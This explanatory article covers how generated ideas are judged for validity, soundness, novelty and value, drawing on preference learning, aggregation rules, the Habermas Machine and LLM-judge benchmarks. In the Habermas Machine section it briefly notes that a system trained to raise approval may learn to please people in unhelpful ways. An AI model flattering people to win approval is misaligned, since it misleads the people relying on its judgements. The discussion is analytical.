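# How an AI system can tell whether a generated idea is valuable to people

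## Producing an idea and judging its worth

Idea evaluation is the task of estimating which ideas are worth carrying out. An *idea* here is a proposal that nobody has yet carried out. Editors, investors and patent examiners have long evaluated ideas by hand. The task has grown because large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to write more of it) can produce hypotheses, product concepts, designs and plans far faster than anyone can read them. The *generator* is whatever produces ideas, and the *judge* is whatever scores or ranks them, whether a person, a panel, a formula or another model.

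Suppose a language model, asked for a research proposal, suggests collecting the instruction leaflets of every electric kettle on sale in Belgium, counting the commas in each, and testing whether leaflets with more commas come with heavier kettles. The proposal is grammatical and has a hypothesis, a source of data and a statistical test. A student could finish the study in two weeks, and probably nobody has done it before, but nobody would act differently whatever the result.

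*Validity* means that an idea obeys the formal rules of its domain, as when code runs or a proof checks. *Soundness* means that the plan could do what it says, and *novelty* is difference from what is already known, to the judge or to the world. *Value* is the benefit the idea brings to specified people, compared with what they would otherwise have, after costs and harms. The kettle study is valid, sound and new, and its value is slightly below zero, since it uses up the student's fortnight. Other ideas fail elsewhere. A program with a missing bracket does not run, though it may be one keystroke away from being useful. A trial of a promising drug on six patients is a well-formed plan that will almost certainly miss a modest benefit. Telling surgeons to wash their hands is no longer new, and it still saves lives. (People disagree about what counts as a benefit and for whom; the kettle study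 is an easy case because it fails on any account.)

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys tests in which the output of AI research systems often had one of these properties but lacked another. In one test, on 102 data-analysis tasks from the sciences, an earlier Claude model could debug its own code and keep the best of three attempts. Its programs ran 92.2% of the time but did the task only 32.4% of the time. Newer models would score higher, but checking that code runs would still not show that it does the task. Another benchmark, built from seven machine-learning research competitions, compared ratings of how novel a method seemed with how much the method improved results. The rank correlation was −0.06, or practically zero. The ratings would therefore not have helped anyone find the methods that worked, though, as Zhang and colleagues point out,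 this does not mean they were wrong about novelty.

### Generate and test

Many systems that search for good ideas produce many candidates, then keep those that pass some test. Programmers call this generate-and-test, and the psychologist Donald Campbell described the human version in 1960 under the name "blind variation and selective retention". *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) traces the theory's history, much of which is a dispute over the word "blind". Campbell gave examples instead of a definition, and later tried to replace the word with "unjustified", meaning that the thinker produces a variation without yet having grounds to believe it will work. He did not mean that variations are random. Thomas Edison searched for a lamp filament in this way. A usable filament had to meet several specifications at once, and candidates often failed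 at least one of them, such as durability.

Trying out every idea is slow, so Campbell also described "vicarious selectors." According to a tribute on the Principia Cybernetica Web, these can turn trials that began blind into an intelligent search guided by earlier knowledge. An engineer who has watched a hundred filaments burn out can reject the next one without lighting it. Any judge that scores an idea without carrying it out works in a similar way, and it is only as good as the match between the past cases and the new idea.

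Gabora (2013) objected to the scheme as an account of human creativity. Discussing Picasso's *Guernica*, Gabora argued that each sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next, so a series of sketches is not a batch from which to select. That seems right for painting, and for any product whose buyers learn what they want by seeing drafts. The objection has less force for AI search, which engineers usually set up with a fixed criterion.

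One recent system follows Campbell very closely. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, gave language models a deliberately sparse description of a scientific problem and asked for an idea and a paper to support it. The model then read the full problem and wrote code for the idea, and an evaluator ran the code and returned a score. The 12 tasks ranged from gene-expression analysis to spacecraft trajectories. To save computation, the team also trained a screening model on the outcomes of 40,733 earlier proposals for the same tasks. The model ranked 5,783 new proposals, and the team discarded the bottom half. The remaining half contained 82% of the proposals that ranked in the top 5% by measured performance, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random. Because the screening model was trained on many results from these same tasks, the 82% figure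 is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new one.

### Creativity, and why valuing is the harder half

Psychologists' standard definition calls an idea creative when it is both original and effective. Some add surprise as a third condition, and Simonton notes that the US Patent Office applies much the same three criteria when it asks whether an invention is new, useful and nonobvious. Simonton turns the three into a formula:

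c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the probability that a person comes up with the idea straight away, u is how useful the idea turns out to be, and v is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1. Originality is 1 − p, and surprise is 1 − v. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 is unusual and very useful, and the person partly knew beforehand how useful it would be. It scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405.

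Because the formula multiplies its three terms, an idea with no utility has no creativity. The kettle study may have an originality close to 1, but its utility, u, is 0, so its creativity, c, is also 0. Averaging the terms would have given it a respectable score just for being odd. The formula also gives some valuable ideas a low creativity score. Mending a leaking school roof keeps the children dry, but it surprises nobody, so c is near 0. All three terms are one person's judgements, which Simonton keeps separate from the consensus of other people, who may well disagree.

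In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden predicted that AI researchers would find it easier to model the generation of new ideas than to automate their evaluation. She argued that calling an idea creative already implies approval, so a program that cannot evaluate its output cannot tell its creative ideas from its merely strange ones. A program can avoid this problem by staying within a style. One set of rules for Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses generates every such house he designed and others he never drew, and all of them look right to an expert because the rules already reflect what makes such a house good. Once a program starts changing its rules, they no longer guarantee good results, and somebody has to state what people value clearly enough for a machine to compute it. This is difficult because people have trouble saying what they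 like about, for example, a Bach fugue, and tastes vary between cultures and periods. Boden identified two bottlenecks, domain expertise and evaluation of the results, which interact because fine judgments of value require expertise.

The joke program Jape produced punning riddles from templates ("What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar."). Kim Binsted, who wrote the program, tested its riddles on children against riddles from joke books. The children generally found the human riddles funnier, but the difference disappeared when Binsted dropped the output of Jape's weakest templates. Boden points out that joke books are heavily selected too, since their writers print only the jokes that seem reasonably funny. A good part of the human advantage in that test therefore came from discarding weak riddles. AM, an early program for mathematical discovery, had built-in rules for what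 was interesting but still produced far more useless items than powerful ones.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, argued that a computer can endlessly combine stored concepts in new ways, but that it is hard to prune the combinations so that many are worth having. She attributed this difficulty to computers' lack of knowledge about the world and its cultures. In *Artificial Creativity*, Boden (2015) still called the inability to decide what is relevant AI's Achilles' heel.

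Boden's argument is partly out of date, because language models now hold much of the cultural knowledge she described as missing. Xu and colleagues also point to mathematics and optimisation as areas where AI agents have beaten the best human solutions. Those are largely areas where a proof checker or a numerical score can quickly and strictly test whether an attempt succeeded. Boden's argument about stating human values has held up better, since a proof checker can confirm a theorem but can't determine whether it was worth proving.

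### Kinds of judge

The oldest way to judge generated ideas is to have a person do it. Karl Sims's graphics program of the early 1990s showed 12 images at a time, and Sims or a gallery visitor picked one or two as parents of the next batch. Boden explains that Sims used human selectors because he had no rule for which visual properties to favour. When a designer does have such a rule, a formula can replace the person. The formula is fast and consistent, but it doesn't account for anything its author left out.

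An *LLM judge* is a large language model instructed to score or compare ideas. A *reward model* is trained, usually on *preference pairs*, which are two ideas with a label showing which one a person or group preferred. It learns to score ideas, and developers then train another model to produce ideas that score higher. The remaining option is a practical test, in which somebody carries out the idea, or a small version of it, and observes the result. This comes closest to observing value directly, but it is slow. A laboratory experiment can take months.

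Real systems combine these methods. Xu and colleagues adopted Simonton's formula and measured each term in a different way. They measured usefulness by running the code. To measure originality, they had a language model group proposals that expressed the same idea, then gave lower scores to proposals in larger groups. A proposal that shares its idea with seven others out of 112 scores 0.56, and one with a unique idea scores 1. An LLM judge estimated how obvious each idea's success would have been, and experts with PhD-level training checked both the groupings and these estimates. The screening model learned from pairs, much as a reward model does, but was used only for filtering.

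The thin problem descriptions improved scores on these measures. Average non-obviousness was 0.713, against 0.609 when the models saw the full description, and originality rose from 0.926 to 0.955. The usefulness of the best 1% of proposals rose from 0.524 to 0.571, but this gain is less certain because it is about the size of the standard errors. "Usefulness" here means improvement on a benchmark. Before the system started, people had decided whether better forecasts of neural activity were needed. The benchmark score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for value, as are ratings, citation counts and sales.

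### What a low base rate does to a good judge

A judge can be right about most ideas and still approve mostly bad ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated ideas are valuable. The *base rate*, the share of generated ideas that are valuable, is 2%. If the judge approves 80% of the valuable ideas and 20% of the rest, it is right about 800 ideas, but only 16 of the 212 it approves are valuable.

| | Valuable | Not valuable | Total |
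|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Rejected | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 212 approved ideas, 16 are valuable, or 7.5%. With b for the base rate, t for the share of valuable ideas that the judge approves and f for the share of the others that it approves, the general formula is:

share of approved ideas that are valuable = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The judge has made the pile almost four-fifths smaller and nearly quadrupled the share of valuable ideas in it. But most of the approved ideas are still bad, because there are so many more bad ideas than good ones that 20% of the bad far outnumber 80% of the good. For half of the approved ideas to be valuable, the judge could approve only about 1.6% of the bad ones while still approving 80% of the good ones. The four good ideas it rejected are also a loss, and sometimes such a loss is serious. Boden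 recalls Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands.

The same arithmetic applies to the screening model above. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 are in the top 5%. If the model keeps 500 proposals, including 82% of the best, 41 of those 50 remain, and their share rises from 5% to 8.2%. That improvement is useful if a computer will run the remaining 500, but much less useful to a person who has to read them.

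Making ideas easier to generate increases their number, and it can also lower the share that are valuable. When writing up a proposal took a month, the effort worked as a rough filter, because few people spend a month on something they think worthless. Suppose that easier writing turns the 1,000 ideas into 10,000, but the number of valuable ones only doubles, from 20 to 40. The same judge now passes 32 good ideas and 1,992 bad ones, so 1.6% of what it approves is valuable. A reader with time for 200 approved ideas would have found about 15 valuable ones before and would now find about three, even though twice as many exist. If the extra ideas were as good on average as the old ones, the share would stay at 7.5% and the only new problem would be the number of ideas to review.

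Something like this happened in 2026 at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review and volunteer moderators check submissions. On 1 October, arXiv limited every author to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Writing on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that AI tools had put in doubt the old practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out new norms and improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month's submissions had produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

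The complaint was about quality as well as volume. Gault (2026), reporting for the news site 404 Media, quotes arXiv on a rise in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in dense AI-written ones, which it calls low-value. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, which could delay good papers by days or weeks.

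The cap doesn't help moderators tell good papers from bad. It raises the share of good papers in the queue only if the heaviest submitters write worse papers than everyone else, as Dietterich's account implies. The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that human bandwidth, rather than the amount of science being done, now determines how much enters the record each month. Someone who uses AI tools to finish three good papers in October has to hold one back until November. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit.

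## Deciding what counts as valuable, and for whom

Before anyone can score ideas for value, someone has to decide whose benefit counts. Suppose a town council has money for one change to its main square. It could let the bars stay open until three in the morning instead of midnight, start a Saturday market, or plant trees with benches under them. Late opening would please the bars' customers, but the people living upstairs would lose some sleep. To rank the three proposals, a judge needs to know who should benefit, for what purpose, over what period, and compared with what, as well as how much harm to other people is acceptable.

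The council might write that the change should give everyone who visits the square or lives on it more reason to be there over the first year than leaving the square as it is would. It should list lost sleep and extra street cleaning as downsides. Small changes to this note can change the answer. If the note covers only the bars' customers, the judge won't count the effects on the neighbours. If it covers only one month, the judge will miss the neighbour who puts up with the noise until spring and then moves away.

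The note still doesn't define "benefit". A judge could assess benefit by what people choose, what they say they want, what they would want if they knew more, how well they fare, or the values and norms they share. Many ideas do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

### What people choose

Economists call the preferences that people show through their choices *revealed preferences*. People usually have to give something up to make a choice but not to offer praise, so a purchase is often better evidence than a compliment. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against treating preferences as the basis of value, but they grant that assuming people act to satisfy their preferences has been "wildly successful" in economics.

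A program that learns from choices has to allow for mistakes. A common model makes the probability that someone chooses option c proportional to

exp(β × U(c))

Here U(c) is how much the person expects to benefit from c, and β is how reliably they pick the better option. If coffee is worth 2 to someone and tea is worth 1, the model gives them a 50% chance of choosing coffee when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and over 99% when β is 5. The program finds the values of U that would make the person's actual choices likely.

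A person's choices alone can't settle what they value. A shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples, but the same purchases fit a shopper who wants exactly that sequence of fruit and cares about nothing else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest also assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A program would then give more weight to a decision somebody considered overnight than to a hurried one.

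*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this kind of inference into a general proposal for AI. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person and infers the goal behind their actions. If a robot simply adopted that goal as its own, then after watching someone make coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive whatever the outcome is worth to the human, but at the start only the human knows what that is. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human values and the human a reason to teach it.

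In their worked example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. If the human makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot will infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains about 4 in the second. The same should apply to someone teaching a system which ideas they like, so a few well-chosen comparisons may be more useful than a list of favourites. In simulations with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the preferences than demonstrations chosen only to collect the most reward. Both players were programs,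 so this is weak evidence about how well real people teach.

The game also assumes that people act rationally, know what they want and keep wanting it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster algorithm that relaxes the assumption of rationality. The other two assumptions are harder to give up. Someone looking at an unfamiliar kind of idea may not yet have a preference for the robot to discover. The basic game also has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing aims only as a possible extension.

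### When behaviour misleads

A guest who empties a bowl of crisps may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this behaviour mathematically and apply the model to online platforms, giving each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post or video, the reflective side is still interested with probability q. While its interest lasts, each item is worth v to it on average, but takes time that would be worth W if spent on something else. With probability p, an item grips the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

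A session therefore has a part that the user wanted, averaging 1/(1 − q) items, and a part that the user did not want, averaging p/(1 − p) items. Adding them up gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
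|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows have the same session length, but one user gains 10 and the other gains nothing. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero benefit. Any further increase makes the user quit, and engagement drops to zero. The platform in this model is trying to make people happy but has misunderstood the evidence.

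One could object that treating the reflective side as the real person is only an assumption of the model. Some people value an aimless evening, and might defend it after reflection. But the model does allow gripping content to be good for people. In another of its cases, more moreish content is also better, and engagement and benefit rise together at first, then diverge. To find the point where they diverge, a platform needs evidence other than behaviour, such as a survey.

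For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm selected tweets by predicting replies, retweets and similar behaviour. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked users questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

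Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread), but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So engagement was a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

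Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without narrowing the range of views. The size of these effects may not carry over, because the pool of tweets was small and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. People may also sincerely want something that is unpleasant for someone else, and asking them more carefully will not solve that problem.

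### What people say they want

*Stated preferences* are what people report when asked. Answering a question gives people a chance to think, so stated preferences can correct for thoughtless behaviour, but they also depend on how the question is asked.

Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, had 121 people rate the novelty, usefulness and creativity of unusual uses for everyday objects and of real suggestions for urban planning. Novelty counted for more when people judged the creativity of the object uses, and usefulness counted for more when they judged the planning suggestions. Raters who scored high on openness and intellect shifted their emphasis more between the two sets. Anyone who asks a panel for "good" or "creative" ideas without saying what they are for leaves each member to choose a standard, and those standards will differ. A short note in the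 request explaining what the ideas are for can address this.

People who lack the facts answer even a clear question poorly. A judge could therefore aim for *informed preferences*, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the most ambitious version, would have AI act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up together for longer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that nobody knows how an AI should work this out, and that people could not inspect a simulation of their wiser selves to see whether it was right.

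In a modest version that avoids this objection for most ideas, the judge tells people the costs, lets them try the thing, and asks them again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a difficulty that this doesn't resolve. Somebody who takes up the violin may come to love music that once bored them. The later taste isn't based on better information than the earlier one, so giving people more information can't settle which taste the judge should serve.

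### Needs, values and norms

Preferences can also shrink to fit people's circumstances, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued. A girl in a village that has never had a school may not ask for one. This is a reason to look at whether people are healthy, rested, fed and able to read. The people affected can help list these needs, and hardly anyone disputes an item such as sleep. This weakens the usual complaint that an official has to write the list and may impose their own tastes, but the complaint is stronger when needs conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They think a good assistant would explain the options and let the person choose.

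Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that people form preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty or health, so a preference is evidence of those values, much as a rating is. In their account, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. A single score records only the result of the weighing. This does little harm for groceries or travel plans, because people make such trade-offs easily. For harder choices, a judge should keep the separate evaluations and sometimes decline to rank two ideas.

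Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with norms that suit an AI system's role and that the people affected have agreed on. A system judging grant proposals would follow the standards of a good grant reviewer, even if the funder enjoys reading about something else. People may not agree on the norms either, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that principles are easier to agree on than a ranking of every outcome, and that each group can use its own norms where a system hardly affects outsiders. They also suggest relying on norms that people *would* agree on if they negotiated. This seems weaker, because somebody has to predict the hypothetical agreement, and the prediction is as hard to check as an extrapolated wish.

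Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect values directly. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and asked what a chatbot should consider when answering one of three awkward questions. In one, a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. The language model GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they paid attention to in their own similar choices, then wrote a "values card". A participant who began with a slogan might end with a card about helping the girl find someone older and wiser to talk to. Such a card gives a judge something more definite to look for in a proposal than the word "tradition" does.

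To combine the cards, the team had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person in each story had become wiser. When most agreed, the team added a link between the two values. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. The team then ranked the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, in which a link from a high-ranking item counts for more. They used this method instead of averaging the cards or holding a simple vote, arguing that different values suit different situations and that averaging would ignore that people learn. In a later survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought that their own value had a fair position.

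Those are high figures for a discussion of abortion. But the language model that conducted the interviews also wrote the stories, so some of the agreement may reflect persuasive writing. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the ranking brought out expertise. "Informed autonomy", the value mentioned most often by women with experience of the abortion question, rose in the ranking as more people took part, while a plain vote count would have moved it down slightly. This evidence covers one value on one question, and only 22% of the 60 relevant conversations produced that value.

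### One idea under three standards

The council's late-opening proposal shows how much an idea's value can depend on the standard used to judge it. Suppose 60 people come to the square for its bars and 40 live above it. The council tries each proposal for a month and counts visits per person. It also asks everyone to rate the proposals from 0 to 10 before the trials and again afterwards, when they have seen the noise readings and their own bar bills.

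| Standard | Group | Late bars | Market | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per month | Visitors | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| | Residents | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| | **Average** | **4.0** | **2.8** | **1.8** |
| Rating before trial | Visitors | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| | Residents | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| | **Average** | **6.2** | **6.8** | **5.8** |
| Rating after trial | Visitors | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| | Residents | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| | **Average** | **4.2** | **6.8** | **5.8** |

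The averages count each of the 100 people once. Late opening ranks first by behaviour, second by stated preference and third by informed preference. Visitors put it first by all three standards, while residents put it last by both preference standards and use it least. The standards differ in how much they reflect the residents' objection. A count of visits can't distinguish an upstairs resident who is kept awake by the bar and never goes there from someone who has no opinion.

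The result also depends on who is asked. Based on the ratings from before the trial, late opening would beat the market if more than two-thirds of the people asked were visitors. The council could easily reach that share by leaving the questionnaires in the bars.

### When people disagree

Averaging has a theoretical defence. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory (rules for consistent choice under uncertainty), and the group always prefers what every member prefers, then the group's utility is a weighted sum:

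U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each numbered U is one person's utility, and the matching w is that person's weight. Harsanyi argued for equal weights because someone who didn't know which member of the group they would be should give every position the same chance. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen, and that one person's 7 can be compared with another's 0. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons between people are clear. For example, a severe illness outweighs the inconvenience of wearing a mask. They add that such a comparison needs a moral justification beyond the utilities themselves.

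Voting needs no common scale, but it ignores how strongly people feel. If everyone on the square votes for their favourite after the trial, late opening wins by 60 to 40, although every resident rates it at zero. A Borda count does better here. It gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so the market wins with 140 points, against 120 for late opening and 40 for the trees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual way of training language models on many people's pooled preferences is equivalent to a Borda count. A developer who trains a reward model on everyone's preference pairs is therefore using a voting rule, perhaps without meaning to.

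Another approach, often called bridging, favours proposals that have support in opposed groups. Twitter's Community Notes feature, which adds corrections to posts, works this way. The council could score each proposal by the lower of its two group averages. After the trial, the market would get 6, the trees 5 and late opening 0. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that bridging rewards empty statements. Their example, from an exercise in which members of the public wrote principles for a chatbot, is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." This is less of a risk for a proposal with a budget and a date, which gives people more to disagree with. Someone still has to choose the groups. If the council divided people by age instead of address, most of the residents' opposition might not show in the averages, because each group would mix residents with other people.

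All these rules count only the people whose preferences the judge has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. The survey correctly measures the users' enjoyment but leaves out the writers. One remedy is to give copyright holders a veto. Another, for judgements about harm, is to give extra weight to the people the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. With a veto, one stubborn neighbour could stop every project on the square, so it is more workable if it covers only certain kinds of harm. For example, the council might rule out any proposal that leaves residents with less than six hours of quiet at night, and then average the ratings of the remaining proposals. This also prevents many small pleasures from outweighing one person's serious loss.

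### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system that combines a generator with predictions of what each member of a group will think. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Small groups in the UK used it to discuss divisive questions, including Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage.

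Tessler and colleagues trained a system over several rounds of data collection to write group statements that maximize the group's approval. Each participant first wrote down an opinion. A language model turned the opinions into candidate statements on behalf of the group, and a reward model predicted how each participant would rate each candidate. The system used these predictions to choose a statement that the group as a whole was likely to endorse. Participants then wrote critiques, which the system used to revise the statement.

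If a model predicts each person's rating separately, a designer can compare choosing the statement with the highest average and choosing the one with the highest minimum, without asking anyone to rate the statements again. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, the model expects five people to rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, and another 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The first statement has the higher average (5.0 against 4.8), but the second has the higher minimum (4 against 2). A model that predicts only the average doesn't allow this comparison, because the minimum can't be worked out from the average.

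Across 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, a change Tessler and colleagues did not find when people only read one another's opinions. They also report that the statements gave a prominent place to dissenting views, which suggests that the system did not win approval by siding with the majority.

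This is good evidence that a system can predict approval well enough to help a group find wording its members endorse, but weaker evidence about the value of the policies. Five people may all approve of a statement on the minimum wage without learning what a higher wage would do to employment. A system trained to raise approval may also learn to please people in unhelpful ways, which a later section discusses. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post at Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. That matters a good deal if the purpose is for neighbours to learn to talk to each other, and less if they need a short text quickly.

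The ratings also come only from people in the group. A group of British residents may all endorse a statement about immigration without any ratings from people waiting for visas. The organisers could recruit some visa applicants. They could instead have the model predict the applicants' ratings, but then nobody in the discussion could say whether the predictions were right.

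## Checking that an idea is sound and new

Estimating how much an idea would benefit people is slow, and the effort is wasted if the idea breaks the rules of its domain or someone has already carried it out, so it makes sense to run the quicker checks first. A program can check validity, meaning whether the idea follows those rules, in seconds. Checking soundness takes a careful reading of the plan, and checking novelty takes a search through earlier work. An idea can pass all of these checks and still benefit nobody, so their main use is to save time on the rest of the evaluation.

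### Validity

A parser is a program that checks whether a text follows the grammar of a formal language. Chemists, for example, can write a molecule as a line of text in SMILES notation, in which CCO stands for ethanol. *GuacaMol* (2018), a set of tests for programs that design molecules, penalises a molecule if its text breaks the grammar or if an atom has an impossible number of bonds. A line with an unclosed bracket fails, and so does a carbon atom with five bonds. A molecule that passes could exist in theory, but it might still be poisonous or impossible to make.

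Programmers use unit tests, which run code on inputs with known correct outputs. A function that sorts three test lists correctly may still crash on an empty list, and it may not be useful to anyone.

A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee. It confirms that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and definitions, so a pass means that the formal statement is true in every case it covers. Someone still has to make sure that the statement is the one they meant to prove. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is a true theorem with a short proof, because there are no such numbers. A generator that writes its own statements could produce theorems like this all day. (Whether a theorem is important is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

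An idea that fails a validity check is often worth repairing rather than discarding. The system can send it back to the generator, since the error message usually shows what went wrong.

### Soundness

A plan can satisfy every formal rule and still be unable to achieve its goal. For example, an experiment may have no comparison group, or use a measure that has little to do with the claim. No parser detects such faults, so systems increasingly use a language model to look for them.

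*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers used papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and asks reviewers to mark soundness separately. From 35,209 submissions between 2022 and 2026, they kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and roughly agreed. They counted papers with an average soundness mark of 3 or more as strong and those with 2 or less as weak, and dropped those in between.

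A language model then turned each paper back into a proposal by copying the hypothesis and planned experiments and leaving out the results. To catch invented details, the team had other models split each proposal into individual claims and look for each one in the paper. They kept a proposal if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 strong and 458 weak.

One of the weak papers proposed using the absolute value function in neural networks and predicted that this would make them well suited to generating images. All three experiments used the same collection of handwritten digits, and the image-generation experiment relied on someone judging the pictures by eye. The reviewers gave the paper an average score of 1.

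Twelve language models judged the proposals under two prompts. The standard prompt described weak and strong work and asked for a classification with reasons. The strict prompt told the model to answer "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear. The table gives the average for all twelve models and the results for four of them.

| Model | Weak approved, standard | Strong approved, standard | Weak approved, strict | Strong approved, strict |
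|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of 12** | **74.0%** | **91.8%** | **19.9%** | **36.2%** |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the standard prompt, the models approved about three-quarters of the weak proposals. Under the strict prompt, they approved only a fifth of the weak proposals, but they also rejected nearly two-thirds of the strong ones. With weak and strong proposals weighted equally, the twelve models' accuracy was 58.9% under the standard prompt and 58.2% under the strict one. A judge that gave the same answer every time would score 50%.

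Raising the pass mark in an exam has the same effect. More weak students fail and so do more good ones, but the exam is no better at telling them apart. Researchers who study perception separate the pass mark from the quality of the judgement with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of strong proposals approved) − z(share of weak proposals approved)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the judge's impressions of weak and strong proposals form two bell curves of equal width, moving the pass mark leaves d′ unchanged, and better judgement raises it. Under the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's d′ falls from about 1.3 to 1.0, so it gets no better at telling weak proposals from strong ones. Its average accuracy still rises from 62.7% to 69.3%, because it had been approving nearly everything and the strict prompt raised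 its pass mark.

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model under the standard prompt, at 69.6%, but it rejected everything under the strict prompt. This may be because the strict prompt included an instruction to prefer "low" if information was incomplete, and a summary of a paper in a few paragraphs is always incomplete.

Which prompt is better depends on the consequences of a mistake. If 30 of 100 proposals are sound, the average model would approve about 28 of them under the standard prompt, along with 52 weak ones. Under the strict prompt, it would approve 11 sound proposals and 14 weak ones. A laboratory that can run 80 small experiments overnight should probably use the standard prompt, while one that needs a month for each experiment might use the strict prompt and accept losing 19 sound ideas.

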